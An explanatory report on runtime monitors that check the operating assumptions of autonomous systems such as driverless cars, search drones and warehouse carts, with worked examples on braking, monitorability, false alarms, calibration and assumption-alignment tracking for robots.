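# Runtime assumption monitors and alignment checkers for autonomous systems

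## Autonomous systems, their assumptions and runtime monitors

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, warehouse robot or self-piloting aircraft, senses its surroundings, chooses its own actions and carries them out without a person directing each one. Its designers rely on conditions they cannot enforce during operation, such as brakes that grip, a clean camera lens and a pedestrian-recognition network that errs no more often than it did in tests. A runtime assumption monitor is a program that checks such a condition while the system runs and reports when it stops being true. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) dates the general idea of checking a running program against a rule to the "reference monitor" of computer security in 1972. Learned components have made these checks more pressing because designers find it hard to predict when such components will fail.

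Some roboticists, including Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, use "alignment" for how well a robot's decision-making algorithms suit its environment, hardware and task. In this sense, alignment also includes fit with a specification. Most writing on AI safety instead uses the word for agreement between an AI system and human values. Pedersen and Crandall (2023) define an alignment checker as a program that continually tracks how far an assumption is true.

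### From sensors to motion

Most autonomous vehicles process information in the same sequence. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes the sequence in Autoware, an open-source driving platform. Perception software turns raw sensor data into a model of where the car is and which objects surround it. Planning software uses that model to compute a trajectory, which is a list of waypoints that each specify a position, a heading and a speed. Control software converts the trajectory into a steering angle and an acceleration, and updates both about every 0.03 seconds. The sensors then measure how the vehicle moved, and the sequence repeats.

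Each stage assumes that the previous stage's output is correct. If perception misses a pedestrian, the planner plans a path as if the road were empty. Torfah, Junges and colleagues studied a short chain of this kind in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021). It was an experimental Boeing system for steering an aircraft along a runway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimated the plane's distance from the centreline using images from a wing-mounted camera, and a controller steered by that estimate. On clear afternoons in the simulator, the plane's own shadow made the network's estimates wrong. The controller responded correctly to the estimates it received, but in most runs the plane left the runway. After the problem was found, retraining on afternoon images removed the effect of the shadows.

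### What testing and proof cover

In this report, a specification is a precise statement of what a component or system must do. A safety requirement is a specification whose violation means harm, such as "no collision". An operating assumption is a condition on the surroundings, hardware, inputs or components that the design or its safety proof relies on.

Writing a good specification is hard. Goodloe's *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* gives the example of "do not hit a pedestrian". An engineer might turn this into a rule that a program can check, such as keeping five metres from any object in the vehicle's path, but that rule may not be what the safety expert wanted. Torfah and colleagues point out that requirements are still usually easier to specify than the conditions under which a system with learned components will meet them, which nobody fully knows. For example,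 a network that reads speed signs may do well on labelled photographs, but its accuracy may still depend on the weather or the car's speed.

Tests cover the conditions that the testers thought to try. A proof covers infinitely many cases at once, but they are cases of a mathematical model that people wrote down. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, make the step from model to machine explicit: a guarantee proved for the model becomes a fact about the real system only if the assumptions that link the two are true. Rushby writes the same thing as a theorem,

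A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R,

which reads: from the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and the design S, the requirement R follows. If one assumption turns out false, the theorem remains correct and stops applying.

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was responding to effectively random numbers. The unit that supplied its motion data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but the restart algorithm assumed that at most one would be faulty. Rushby adds that monitoring this assumption directly would not have been feasible, since software cannot always tell that a component is faulty.

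Researchers also leave many of their assumptions unstated. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Over half of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned the mathematical model, and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, though missed obstacles and misread lanes are well-known causes of unsafe behaviour.

Makers write down one broad boundary, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions under which a system is specified to operate, such as road types, speed limits, weather and lighting. According to the law firm Sidley, the draft of the first global rules for automated driving requires manufacturers to describe the ODD. A UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

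### A cart on a wet floor

For example, a warehouse cart might drive at 4 m/s with a sensor that detects obstacles 8 m ahead. Its computer needs 0.5 s to react, during which the cart covers 2 m. Braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a takes v²/2a metres, here 8/a, so the stopping distance is 2 + 8/a metres. The designers assume that the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s². It follows that the cart stops within 6 m, at least 2 m short of a stationary obstacle, as long as the sensor works.

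| Deceleration (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Assumption: at least 2 m/s² | Requirement: no collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.2 | holds | met |
| 2 | 6 | holds | met |
| 1.6 | 7 | broken | met |
| 1.33 | 8 | broken | barely met |
| 1 | 10 | broken | violated |

On a wet floor where the brakes slow the cart at only 1 m/s², it needs 10 m to stop but has 8 m, so it hits the obstacle at 2 m/s.

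A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and reports whether a stated condition holds. In Goodloe's more technical terms, it checks whether a record of the system's states satisfies a logical specification. The engineers could give the cart a monitor for "no collision", which would report a violation at the moment of impact, 2.5 s after the obstacle came into range. If they tightened the condition to "keep half a metre clear", the monitor would report the violation about a quarter of a second earlier.

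Or they could monitor the assumption. Whenever the cart brakes hard, at a corner or a loading bay, a program can compare the deceleration it achieves with the 2 m/s² that the design needs, even with no obstacle nearby. Early detection matters because a cart that brakes at only 1 m/s² cannot stop in time once the obstacle appears. It needs 10 m and sees only 8. It could have avoided the collision only by going slower beforehand. At 3.5 m/s, it stops in 7.9 m on the same wet floor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the general point that detecting an anomaly is ineffective if the response comes after safe intervention has become infeasible.

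 That framework (2026) therefore wants every monitored condition to come with a required response and a deadline for it.

There is some evidence from software agents that watching for precursors helps. *SafetyDrift* (2026) compared monitors for AI agents that use tools such as file access. A monitor that checked only for the dangerous step caught 44.7% of violations, while one that used milder earlier steps to estimate whether the run would lead to a violation caught 94.7%, typically three to four steps ahead.

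A monitor that warns early will sometimes do so when the cart can still stop in time. This happens in the middle rows of the table, between 1.33 and 2 m/s², where the assumption is violated. Rushby accepts that a violated assumption need not mean imminent failure, and that a sensible response may be anything from a log entry to a repair. The cart can also crash while the assumption holds. For example, the brakes may grip perfectly while the cart runs into a glass door that its sensor cannot detect, and a brake monitor would not catch this.

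Sometimes there is too little evidence to decide whether an assumption holds. If the cart has braked only gently since it entered the wet aisle, nobody knows how much grip is left. For such cases, Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives monitors an inconclusive verdict alongside true and false. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) warns against treating the absence of a detected violation as proof that a condition holds, and adds that periodic checks alone cannot protect an assumption that can fail arbitrarily fast. For example, a patch of oil just in front of the obstacle would reduce the cart's grip too suddenly for the brake monitor to help.

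Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, turn all this into a division of labour. Engineers prove before deployment that the guarantee follows from the assumption; afterwards a monitor checks the assumption and raises an alarm if it fails. Ishii tried the combination on Autoware's controller. The proof showed that a simplified vehicle stays close to its course and can reach the next waypoint, provided that its steering and speed obey certain constraints. A script then checked those constraints in recordings of simulated drives, cut into more than 2,600 short stretches. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the results in the simpler of two simulators were these:

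- In 83.9% of stretches the constraints held and the car reached the waypoint.
- In 5.7% the car broke a constraint and missed the waypoint.
- In 1.1% it broke a constraint and reached the waypoint anyway.
- In none did the constraints hold while the car missed.

The proof did not apply to the other 9.4% because they did not meet its starting conditions. About one alarm in six was therefore harmless, as with the cart at 1.6 m/s².

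### False alarms, missed alarms and calibration

A false alarm is a warning that no failure follows, and a missed alarm is a failure that occurs without a warning. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports counts for a very simple monitor tested on 100 driving plans. The monitor flags a plan if it leaves a gap of less than two seconds to the vehicle ahead.

| | Unsafe plans | Safe plans |
|---|---|---|
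| Alarm | 4 | 33 (false alarms) |
| No alarm | 5 (missed alarms) | 58 |

The monitor caught 44% of the unsafe plans and raised a false alarm on 36% of the safe ones. Because safe plans were ten times as common, only 4 of its 37 alarms were correct. People soon learn to ignore a monitor like this, which is why Torfah and colleagues reject monitors that avoid every missed alarm no matter how many false alarms they raise. They still consider a missed alarm the worse error, so they trained their runway monitor to miss fewer dangers even though it would raise more false alarms.

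A monitor can also cap the chance of a false alarm in advance. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose design assumes that it slips backwards on one step in four. A single slip is consistent with that assumption, so the monitor places a running bet against it over many steps. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1, gains at each slip and loses a little at each forward step. The odds are set so that its wealth does not grow on average while the assumption holds. If the alarm sounds only when wealth reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the robot runs. This guarantee does not cover missed alarms, and experiments are needed to measure how quickly the monitor detects a real change.

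Most monitors compute a score, and their designers choose the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. A low threshold catches more failures and raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of harmless cases flagged, for every possible threshold. In *SafetyDrift*, thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5 caught over 90% of violations with false alarms below 15%.

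The area under this curve measures the monitor's discriminability. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success. If three failed runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two successful runs score 0.5 and 0.2, the failed run has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the area is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and the area is 1 when every failure scores higher than every success.

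Calibration is separate from the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on how the monitor ranks the runs. A monitor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often failures occur, so about one in five of the runs it gives a 20% chance of failure should fail. Halving all of a calibrated monitor's probabilities would make it miscalibrated but leave the area unchanged, because the runs would stay in the same order. Conversely, a monitor that reported a 9% risk for each of the hundred driving plans above would be perfectly calibrated on that set, but its area would be 0.5 and it would not help distinguish the nine unsafe plans from the rest.

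## What an assumption is and when it can be checked

The designers of the warehouse cart wrote down the deceleration they relied on, and an accelerometer can measure it. Many assumptions are harder to check. Some are missing from the model the designers analysed, some concern facts that no sensor on the machine can measure, and some cannot be settled by any amount of observation.

### Explicit and implicit assumptions

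In *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions* (2021), Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues used temporal task planning to fly drones. In this method, engineers describe a mission and its surroundings in a logic for statements about time, and software computes a plan that provably completes the mission. The software needs a simplified model of the world, so the engineers divide the map into cells and reduce the flight to events such as "go to cell 7", "arrived at cell 7" and "no person seen".

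Engineers write an explicit assumption into this model. The model for a search-and-rescue flight contains three:

- When the plan sends the drone to a cell, the drone eventually arrives there.
- When the plan asks whether a person is in the cell, the answer comes before the drone leaves.
- While the drone is flying to one cell, it does not report arriving at another.

An implicit assumption is one that the model does not represent. For example, the plan treats a photograph taken in a cell as covering the whole cell, which is true only if the drone is close to the cell's centre and nearly level. The model has no variable for roll (sideways tilt) or pitch (forward or backward tilt), so the planning software cannot account for either.

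The size of the cells also depends on an unstated assumption. Suppose the camera can detect anyone within 5 m of the point below the drone, and the drone may be up to 1 m from where it should be. To see the whole cell from above its centre, the drone needs every point of the cell to be within 4 m of that centre. Once the engineers have drawn the cells, the planning problem no longer includes the 5 m and 1 m figures, but the plan still depends on them.

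Zudaire and colleagues express the whole argument as a chain of implications, where A stands for assumptions and G for the goal:

A(real world) → A(model) → G(model) → G(real world)

The planning software proves only the middle step. The first step could fail if a gust keeps the drone from reaching a cell. The last step fails if the drone visits every cell but photographs only parts of some. The paper classes both steps, and the real-world assumptions themselves, as implicit.

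Failures of this kind can go unnoticed. Suppose the drone requests a photograph over cell 7, but its camera is slow and takes the picture after the drone has crossed into cell 8. The picture shows nobody, the plan marks cell 7 as searched, and the rescuers conclude the missing person is not there. Zudaire and colleagues call this a silent mission failure, meaning that the mission has not achieved its goal and its users cannot tell.

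### A photograph monitor, step by step

The team wrote its monitors in HLola, a language based on streams. A stream has one value for each instant, such as successive altitude readings. Engineers write equations that define new streams from the sensor streams, and HLola runs these equations as a monitor. An equation can look back only a fixed number of instants, so engineers can calculate before the flight how much memory the monitor will need.

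One monitor from the team's follow-up paper, Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues, in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification* (2022), checks the drone's position and tilt while the camera is working. At every instant it does the following:

1. It reads the drone's position, height, roll and pitch, and any messages to or from the camera.
2. It smooths the position readings to reduce sensor noise.
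3. It determines whether a photograph is in progress, which is the case from the capture command until the camera's response.
4. It tests whether the drone is within 1 m of its target, above a minimum height, and within 0.0523 radians (3°) of level in both roll and pitch.
5. It reports a violation if a photograph is in progress and any of these tests fails.

Here is an invented run in which height and pitch stay within their limits:

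| Instant | Photograph in progress | Distance from target (m) | Roll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 2.4 | 8° | no violation |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 2° | no violation |
| 3 | yes | 0.5 | 5° | violation |
| 4 | no | 0.7 | 6° | no violation |

The drone tilts most at instant 1, but this does no harm because the camera is idle. The monitor has to cover the whole time the camera is taking a picture, because a cheap camera can need several seconds for a high-resolution picture and nobody knows exactly when it records the image.

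The monitor checks a condition that is stricter than coverage of the cell but easier to measure, and meeting it should ensure coverage. At the team's flying height of 8.5 m, a roll of 5° shifts the centre of a downward-facing camera's picture by about 0.7 m, and the picture might still include the whole cell. After a violation, the searchers know that the result for this cell is inconclusive, and the drone can go back for another picture.

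### Real and simulated flights

The team tested this kind of monitor on a real search flight with a small commercial quadcopter, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, carrying a Raspberry Pi Zero W computer. The search area had 116 locations, each a 4 m by 4 m cell. The monitors analysed the flight log after landing and detected violations of the assumptions, using about 13.4 MB of memory.

The other missions took place in a simulator, where a fixed-wing aircraft patrolled three locations at a height of 100 m. Its path planner assumed that the aircraft turns with a constant radius, which requires a roughly constant speed over the ground. Wind violates this assumption. The monitor therefore used a simplified model of the aircraft and a copy of its guidance algorithm to simulate the rest of the leg from the current position, tilt and wind. It then predicted how far from the target the aircraft would pass.

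The researchers gradually increased the wind. On the second trip from A to B, the predicted miss rose above 100 m, and the system computed new paths until it found one that would reach B. After the second visit to C, the wind was too strong, and the system sent the aircraft back to its launch point. In another simulation, the monitor sent its predictions to the mission plan as events. When it predicted that the aircraft would miss A completely, the plan skipped A and went on to B. On the next leg, the predicted drift was so large that the plan aborted the mission.

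These monitors raised the alarm before the aircraft had missed anything, while the photograph monitor can only report a bad picture as the camera takes it. The flights show that such monitors can run on very small computers, but the papers describe a few missions and give no rates of false or missed alarms, so we can't tell from them how reliable the alarms are.

### One model for the proof and the monitor

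If engineers write the monitor separately from the proof, the two may describe different assumptions. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, avoided this by generating both from a single description of the environment.

Their example was a cruise control that receives four yes-or-no facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. To verify the program, they used a model checker, which is software that explores every state a program can reach. Without assumptions, it has to consider all 16 combinations of the four facts at every step. The researchers then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. This left 10 combinations, reduced the number of states from 4,906 to 1,677, and cut the proof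 time from about 31 minutes to about 8.

The same description also serves as a monitor. It defines which sequences of events can occur, and the monitor follows it event by event as the car drives. If an event does not fit any permitted sequence, the monitor reports an error.

The researchers then changed the program so that it would never override the driver. Without the assumptions, the model checker could no longer verify the program, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions prevents the car from ever braking. With the assumptions, verification succeeded. In a driving simulator, the verified program could still crash the car if the driver accelerated in unsafe conditions. The monitor logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, naming the event that broke the assumption.

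Ferrando and colleagues recommend running the monitor during testing as well. If it reports a violation then, the developers can correct the description and repeat the proof. If it reports one after deployment, a person or a failsafe system should take control, or the car's safety should be reassessed.

Yes-or-no facts are too coarse to describe a machine whose safety depends on speeds and distances, so engineers model it as a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions, such as "start braking", with continuous motion. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) introduced a method that turns a verified hybrid model into a runtime check. Each time new sensor readings arrive, the check tests whether the model could have produced the change from the previous ones.

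The cart can illustrate the idea. Let x and v be its position and speed at one reading, and x⁺ and v⁺ the values t seconds later. In the model, the braking cart loses speed at a constant rate a between readings, and a is at least 2 m/s². Therefore

v⁺ = v − at and x⁺ = x + vt − at²/2.

The monitor has to determine whether any a of at least 2 satisfies both equations. Engineers can do most of this work in advance. The first equation gives a = (v − v⁺)/t. Substituting this into the second equation and into the requirement a ≥ 2 leaves two conditions without a:

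v⁺ ≤ v − 2t and x⁺ − x = (v + v⁺)t/2.

At runtime, the monitor only has to insert the readings. If the cart starts to brake at 4 m/s and the next reading comes 0.1 s later, its speed should be at most 3.8 m/s. On the wet floor it is 3.9 m/s, so the monitor reports a violation.

The condition on x also guards against a misleading speed reading. Suppose the wheels almost lock, and a sensor on the wheels reports 3 m/s while the cart slides on at 3.9 m/s. The speed condition holds, but a separate position sensor shows that the cart has travelled nearly 0.4 m, whereas a cart slowing evenly from 4 to 3 m/s would have travelled 0.35 m. A real monitor would need tolerances for sensor noise that are smaller than this difference of about 5 cm.

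A check like this tests all of the model's assumptions about motion together, including those that nobody thought to list, but it cannot test what the model leaves out, such as the glass door that the cart's sensor cannot detect.

### What a violation means

Like Rushby's theorem, a proof of "if A, then safe" remains correct when A is false, but it then gives no information about whether the system will crash. Mitsch and Platzer write that "all bets are off" if the real system does not fit the model.

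Silent mission failures have the same logical form. When the late photograph breaks an assumption, the statement "if the assumptions hold, the search is complete" remains true. The planning software made no mistake, but the missing person may still be in cell 7.

A violation may also be harmless, as with the cart that stops in time at 1.6 m/s². Ferrando and colleagues give the example of a driver who presses both pedals at once without causing a crash. A harmless alarm can occur because the monitor's condition is stricter than the assumption, as when a picture taken at a roll of 5° still covers its cell. It can also occur because the assumption is stricter than the goal requires, as when the picture misses a corner of the cell but nobody is there.

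A violation therefore removes a reason for believing that the system is safe, and the engineers need another reason to keep running it. This could be a second proof that relies on weaker assumptions, or a calculation that bounds the chance that the system stays safe after the violation. The rescuers' case is simpler because they can treat cell 7 as unsearched.

### What a finite record can settle

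A monitor has only the readings up to the present, while many conditions concern the whole future. A condition is monitorable if some finite stretch of observations can confirm or refute it. Four conditions on the cart show the possibilities:

| Condition | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The speed never exceeds 5 m/s | no | yes, at the first higher reading |
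| The cart eventually reaches the dock | yes, on arrival | no |
| The cart reaches the dock within 60 s | yes, on arrival | yes, after 60 s |
| The cart returns to the dock infinitely often | no | no |

The cart could still exceed 5 m/s in the next second even if it has stayed below that speed for an hour, and it could still reach the dock after an hour without doing so. No number of past returns to the dock can show whether it will keep returning forever.

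Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains the formal definition, which sorts finite records by their possible continuations. A record is a good prefix if every continuation satisfies the condition, and a bad prefix if every continuation violates it. It is an ugly prefix if it can never be extended into a good or bad one. A condition is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. Every prefix is ugly for the condition "the cart returns to the dock infinitely often", so a monitor for it would never reach a verdict.

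Two of the three explicit assumptions in the drone's model are easy to refute. One is refuted as soon as the drone leaves the cell before the camera has answered, and the other as soon as the drone reports arriving at the wrong cell. The third assumption is that the drone eventually arrives wherever the plan sends it. No finite record can refute it, because a late drone may still arrive, and none can confirm it, because the plan may later send the drone somewhere else.

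Some monitors give provisional verdicts for conditions like this. In the scheme Schirmer describes, the monitor would report "presumably false" while the drone is on its way and "presumably true" once it has arrived. These verdicts describe the current position and don't predict anything, so the monitor would report "presumably false" during every flight between cells, including those that go well.

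Engineers usually make a condition like "the drone will reach the next waypoint" refutable by adding a deadline. Schirmer flew a drone through ten waypoints with a monitor that allowed it 30 seconds to come within 5 m of each one. The monitor detected that the drone took too long to reach waypoint 4 and never came within 5 m of waypoint 9. But the deadline is also a new assumption. A drone that arrives after 35 seconds violates the monitor's condition even though it has done what the original plan required.

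### Using a model to reach a verdict sooner

The table above covers the case where anything could happen next. In practice, engineers know a good deal about what their system can do. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) gives the monitor this knowledge as a model, so the monitor considers only continuations that the model can produce.

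The monitor keeps track of every state the system could be in, given the readings so far. It does this separately for runs of the model that satisfy the condition and for runs that violate it. After each reading, it moves all these states one step forward in the model and deletes those that conflict with the reading. The verdict depends on what is left:

| Runs that satisfy the condition | Runs that violate the condition | Verdict |
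|---|---|---|
| some left | some left | unknown |
| some left | none left | satisfied |
| none left | some left | violated |
| none left | none left | out of model |

*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) gives the example of a condition that whenever somebody switches on a water heater, the water eventually reaches 100 degrees. Without a model, no finite record can refute this condition.

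In their model, the temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is on, until it reaches 100, and falls by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is off, until it reaches 0. Once the heater is on, only a fault can turn it off, and a fault is permanent. The monitor receives the temperature and the switch-on commands, but no direct reading of whether the heater is on or a fault has occurred.

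Suppose somebody switches the heater on, and the monitor, which observes only the temperature, gets 0, 20 and 10 as its first three readings. The rise to 20 implies that the heater was on, and the fall to 10 implies that it went off. In the model, only a fault could have caused this, and after a fault the heater never comes on again. The water will therefore never reach 100 degrees, so the monitor reports a violation at the third reading.

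The model also lets the monitor reach a verdict before a deadline. If the water has to reach 100 degrees within seven steps and is still below 40 after four, even the fastest possible heating would leave it below 100, so the monitor can report the violation three steps early.

In the 2019 paper, the researchers applied the method to a simulated bottling line where a hidden fault can leave a bottle without one of its two ingredients. With a model of the line, the monitor reported the violation at step 6, before the bottle had left the first filling position, rather than at step 10, when the bottle had reached the end of the line. The researchers also built monitors for 55 common specification patterns and added an assumption that one of the events happens at most twice. This assumption made eight unmonitorable patterns monitorable and allowed 15 monitors to reach a verdict earlier.

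All of these verdicts depend on the model. Suppose the heater is working, and the temperature falls from 20 to 10 because somebody pours in cold water. The model does not include this possibility, so the monitor wrongly reports a violation. If the next temperature is 25, the readings no longer fit any run of the model, and the verdict changes to "out of model". Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues proved in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* that, for a real-time version of the method, a definite verdict can change only in this way.

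The same paper proves that a more restrictive model never makes the verdicts less specific, so engineers have a reason to restrict the model as much as they can. But each restriction they add is another assumption that may be false. A false assumption can produce a definite but wrong verdict, which stands until the readings contradict it.

"Out of model" is itself the verdict of an assumption monitor. If engineers replace the condition with one that is always true, the monitor tests only whether the system still behaves like its model, which the ModelPlex check also tests. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass shows only that at least one run of the model fits the readings, and the system's hidden state may still differ from the state in that run.

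### What the system must sense

Engineers usually write their assumptions first and look for ways to check them afterwards. In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) proposes making checkability a requirement from the start. An algorithm would analyse the system and compute assumptions under which the system can guarantee correct operation and which it can monitor efficiently while it runs.

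Whether an assumption can be checked depends partly on how engineers phrase it. The cart's designers could assume that the floor is dry, but the cart has no sensor for this. They could assume that the friction between wheels and floor is high enough, but the cart could estimate friction only by braking. Or they could assume that full braking decelerates the cart by at least 2 m/s². An accelerometer can check this, but only when the cart brakes hard. The designers could have the cart brake briefly at the entrance to every aisle. Changing its behavior in this way would let it check the assumption before it meets an obstacle, but each trip would take longer.

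Some assumptions cannot be checked this way. The search drone's plan relies on its person detector reporting a person exactly when one is within range. To check this during the flight, a monitor would need to know where the person is, which is what the search is meant to find out. The team could first fly the drone over a dummy placed at a known spot, but this would show only that the detector recognised one dummy in that light and against that background.

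### From single parts to the whole operation

The checks described so far range from a camera's timing to the route of a whole patrol. Schirmer arranges such checks in a hierarchy of five levels: item, system, aircraft, mission and operation. The first three come from aviation standards. Schirmer adds the mission and the operation because the safety case for an autonomous aircraft depends increasingly on where it flies and what it does there.

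| Level | What the check concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | a single component | the lidar delivers at least one valid measurement per second |
| System | several components that work together | the measured acceleration over one second matches the change in speed |
| Aircraft | the outputs of several systems | the altimeter shows a climb within one second of a command to climb |
| Mission | whether the task is still feasible | the battery has enough charge to reach the target |
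| Operation | the limits on all missions | the aircraft stays inside its permitted area |

The cart's test of whether speed and distance agree belongs at the system level, and the predictions of a missed target on the windy patrol belong at the mission level. The hierarchy includes safety requirements as well as assumptions, and the same condition can be either, depending on whose argument uses it. Staying inside the permitted area is a requirement for the drone's pilot but an assumption for the authority that approved the flight. European rules accept riskier civil drone flights based on a risk assessment of the aircraft and its operation, and an assessment for an empty field does not apply to the village next to it.

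Higher-level checks depend on the parts below them. A program can reliably tell whether the drone is inside the permitted area only if the satellite receiver gives the right position. If the receiver is wrong by 200 m, the monitor may report that the drone is inside the area while it is over the village. An item-level check on the receiver would help, but it depends on a clock, a processor and perhaps a second receiver.

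### Monitors with assumptions of their own

One objection to the whole approach is that if a monitor relies on its own assumptions, it seems to need a second monitor to check them, and the second would need a third. Engineers have to stop somewhere, and the last monitor's assumptions go unchecked.

People make mistakes when they write monitors. Schirmer re-examined ten monitor specifications that colleagues had written after interviewing engineers at the German Aerospace Center. The colleagues had tested the specifications on log files and in simulation, and considered them correct. Schirmer added assumptions about each monitor's inputs and requirements for its outputs, then used a program to try to prove that the outputs meet the requirements whenever the assumptions hold. The program found errors in four specifications, and found that a fifth allowed the monitor to recommend two alternative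 responses at the same time.

One of the faulty monitors was supposed to warn when less than 50%, 25% or 10% of the fuel remained, but its formula computed the share of fuel already used. All three warnings would therefore be active at take-off and switch off one by one as the tank emptied. Another monitor lacked an absolute value, as does the simplified photograph monitor that Zudaire and colleagues published in 2021. That monitor tests whether the roll is less than 3°, so a drone leaning 20° to the other side (a roll of −20°) would pass. The 2022 version takes the absolute value.

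A proof can remove many of these errors and needs no monitor of its own while the system runs, but it needs assumptions about the monitor's inputs, for example that the reported speed stays within the range given in the sensor's documentation. Schirmer's method checks these simple assumptions during operation and runs the checks that need more computation, those on the monitor's outputs, only after an assumption fails. In a benchmark on log files without violations, this reduced the running time by up to 64% compared with running every check all the time. When every event violated an assumption, it increased the running time by up to 34%.

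*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) generates both the controller and its monitors from a verified model, with proofs that extend down to the executable program. It uses three separate proof systems to reduce the amount of software that people have to trust without proof. The remaining assumption is that the physical surroundings behave as the model describes, and the monitors check this while the robot runs.

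The objection is therefore right that some assumptions always go unchecked. But a monitor can still be useful, because its assumptions may be simpler than those it checks and may fail on different occasions. Suppose the cart's brakes are too weak on one trip in 100, and the accelerometer that monitors them is faulty on one trip in 100. If the faults are independent, they coincide on one trip in 10,000.

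If the faults have a common cause, most of this benefit disappears. For example, a monitor that measures braking with the wheel sensor goes wrong when the wheels lock, which is also when the cart most needs a warning. The accelerometer is better because it works the same way on wet and dry floors.

Some components can't be checked so simply. Checking the drone's person detector requires another way to tell whether a person is in the picture, which in practice means a second detector. The second detector will make mistakes too, and if it uses the same camera, both may miss a person standing in shadow.

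## Alignment checkers and progress checkers

A monitor on the warehouse cart can detect that the brakes are weaker than the design requires, but it does not predict whether the cart will still finish its delivery. Assumption-alignment tracking estimates this. Engineers write a small program to check each assumption, record the programs' outputs over many runs, and compare the current run with those records to forecast whether it will succeed. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (2022), by Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, introduced the method. Cao and colleagues generalised it a year later and tested it on two more systems.

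Unlike a proof, this kind of forecast remains informative after an assumption fails. But its accuracy depends on how closely the current run matches the recorded ones.

### Fit with the world and fit with the goal

In an earlier paper from the same research group, *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems* (2020), Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich distinguish "model alignment" from "goal alignment". Model alignment is the fit between the world model used by a robot's algorithms and the robot's actual surroundings and hardware. Goal alignment is the fit between the algorithms' objective and what the user wants.

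One example is a robot on a long mission that records each state, the action it took and the state that followed. If these records differ significantly from what its model predicts, the model is wrong. If the records match the model, but a separate test for completed tasks keeps reporting failures, the objective is probably wrong. The robot could then work out a better objective by watching a person do the task.

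*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical guarantee to the comparison between model and records. Before each step, the monitor uses the model to predict the next state. After the step, it updates an interval that contains, with high probability, the true score for how closely the model's predictions match the system's behaviour. One variant compares two models, and another weights the score for a particular task. These monitors measure how well a model fits but do not estimate whether the robot will finish its work.

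Assumption-alignment tracking also deals mainly with model alignment, but it breaks alignment into many small assumptions and links them to success.

### Listing the assumptions and writing the checkers

In the first study, a simulated robot has to drive through a maze to its charger within a time limit, using a camera that looks down on the whole maze. Three generators, which is the researchers' word for decision-making algorithms, control the robot. The mapper locates the robot, the charger and the obstacles in each image. The planner computes a path, and the controller turns the path into wheel movements. For each generator, the researchers listed what it assumes about its inputs and what they expect of its outputs:

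| Generator | Assumptions about inputs | Assumption about outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | images are up to date, have the specified colours and show little noise or distortion; the camera is in its expected place and points down; only the robot is blue and only the charger is red; both are visible; all obstacles are visible and none is white | the map is accurate and consistent |
| Planner | the map is correct; the robot has the expected size and shape; nothing else moves; all open floor is equally easy to cross; a path exists that the search can find within 1,500 iterations | the path has a consistent length |
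| Controller | the path is feasible; the motors respond; the robot turns and drives at the expected speeds and goes straight when told to | the robot moves through the maze as expected |

If all of this holds, the robot should also approach the charger at the expected rate, which the researchers check as well.

A program can check many of the input assumptions before the robot moves. For example, a single image is enough to show that the camera is noisy. The program can check most output assumptions only after the generators have run for a while. It cannot tell whether the map is consistent, for instance, until the mapper has produced at least two maps. Violated output assumptions often result from violated input assumptions. Cao and colleagues noticed that camera noise often made the checkers report faulty motors, so a violation does not always identify the part that is at fault.

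The alignment checkers in this study return only true or false. Pedersen and Crandall, in *AlegAATr the Bandit* (2023), use scores between 0 and 1 for a simulated robot that arranges nine blocks on a table. One of their checkers tests the assumption that no block is too close to another for the gripper to grasp it. If the robot can grip G blocks and cannot grip U blocks, the score is

- 1 if U = 0,
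- G / 2(G + U) if the robot can grip some blocks but not others,
- 0 if it can grip none.

If the robot can't grip one of the nine blocks, the score falls from 1 to 8/18, or about 0.44. The steep drop is reasonable, since one such block can prevent the robot from finishing.

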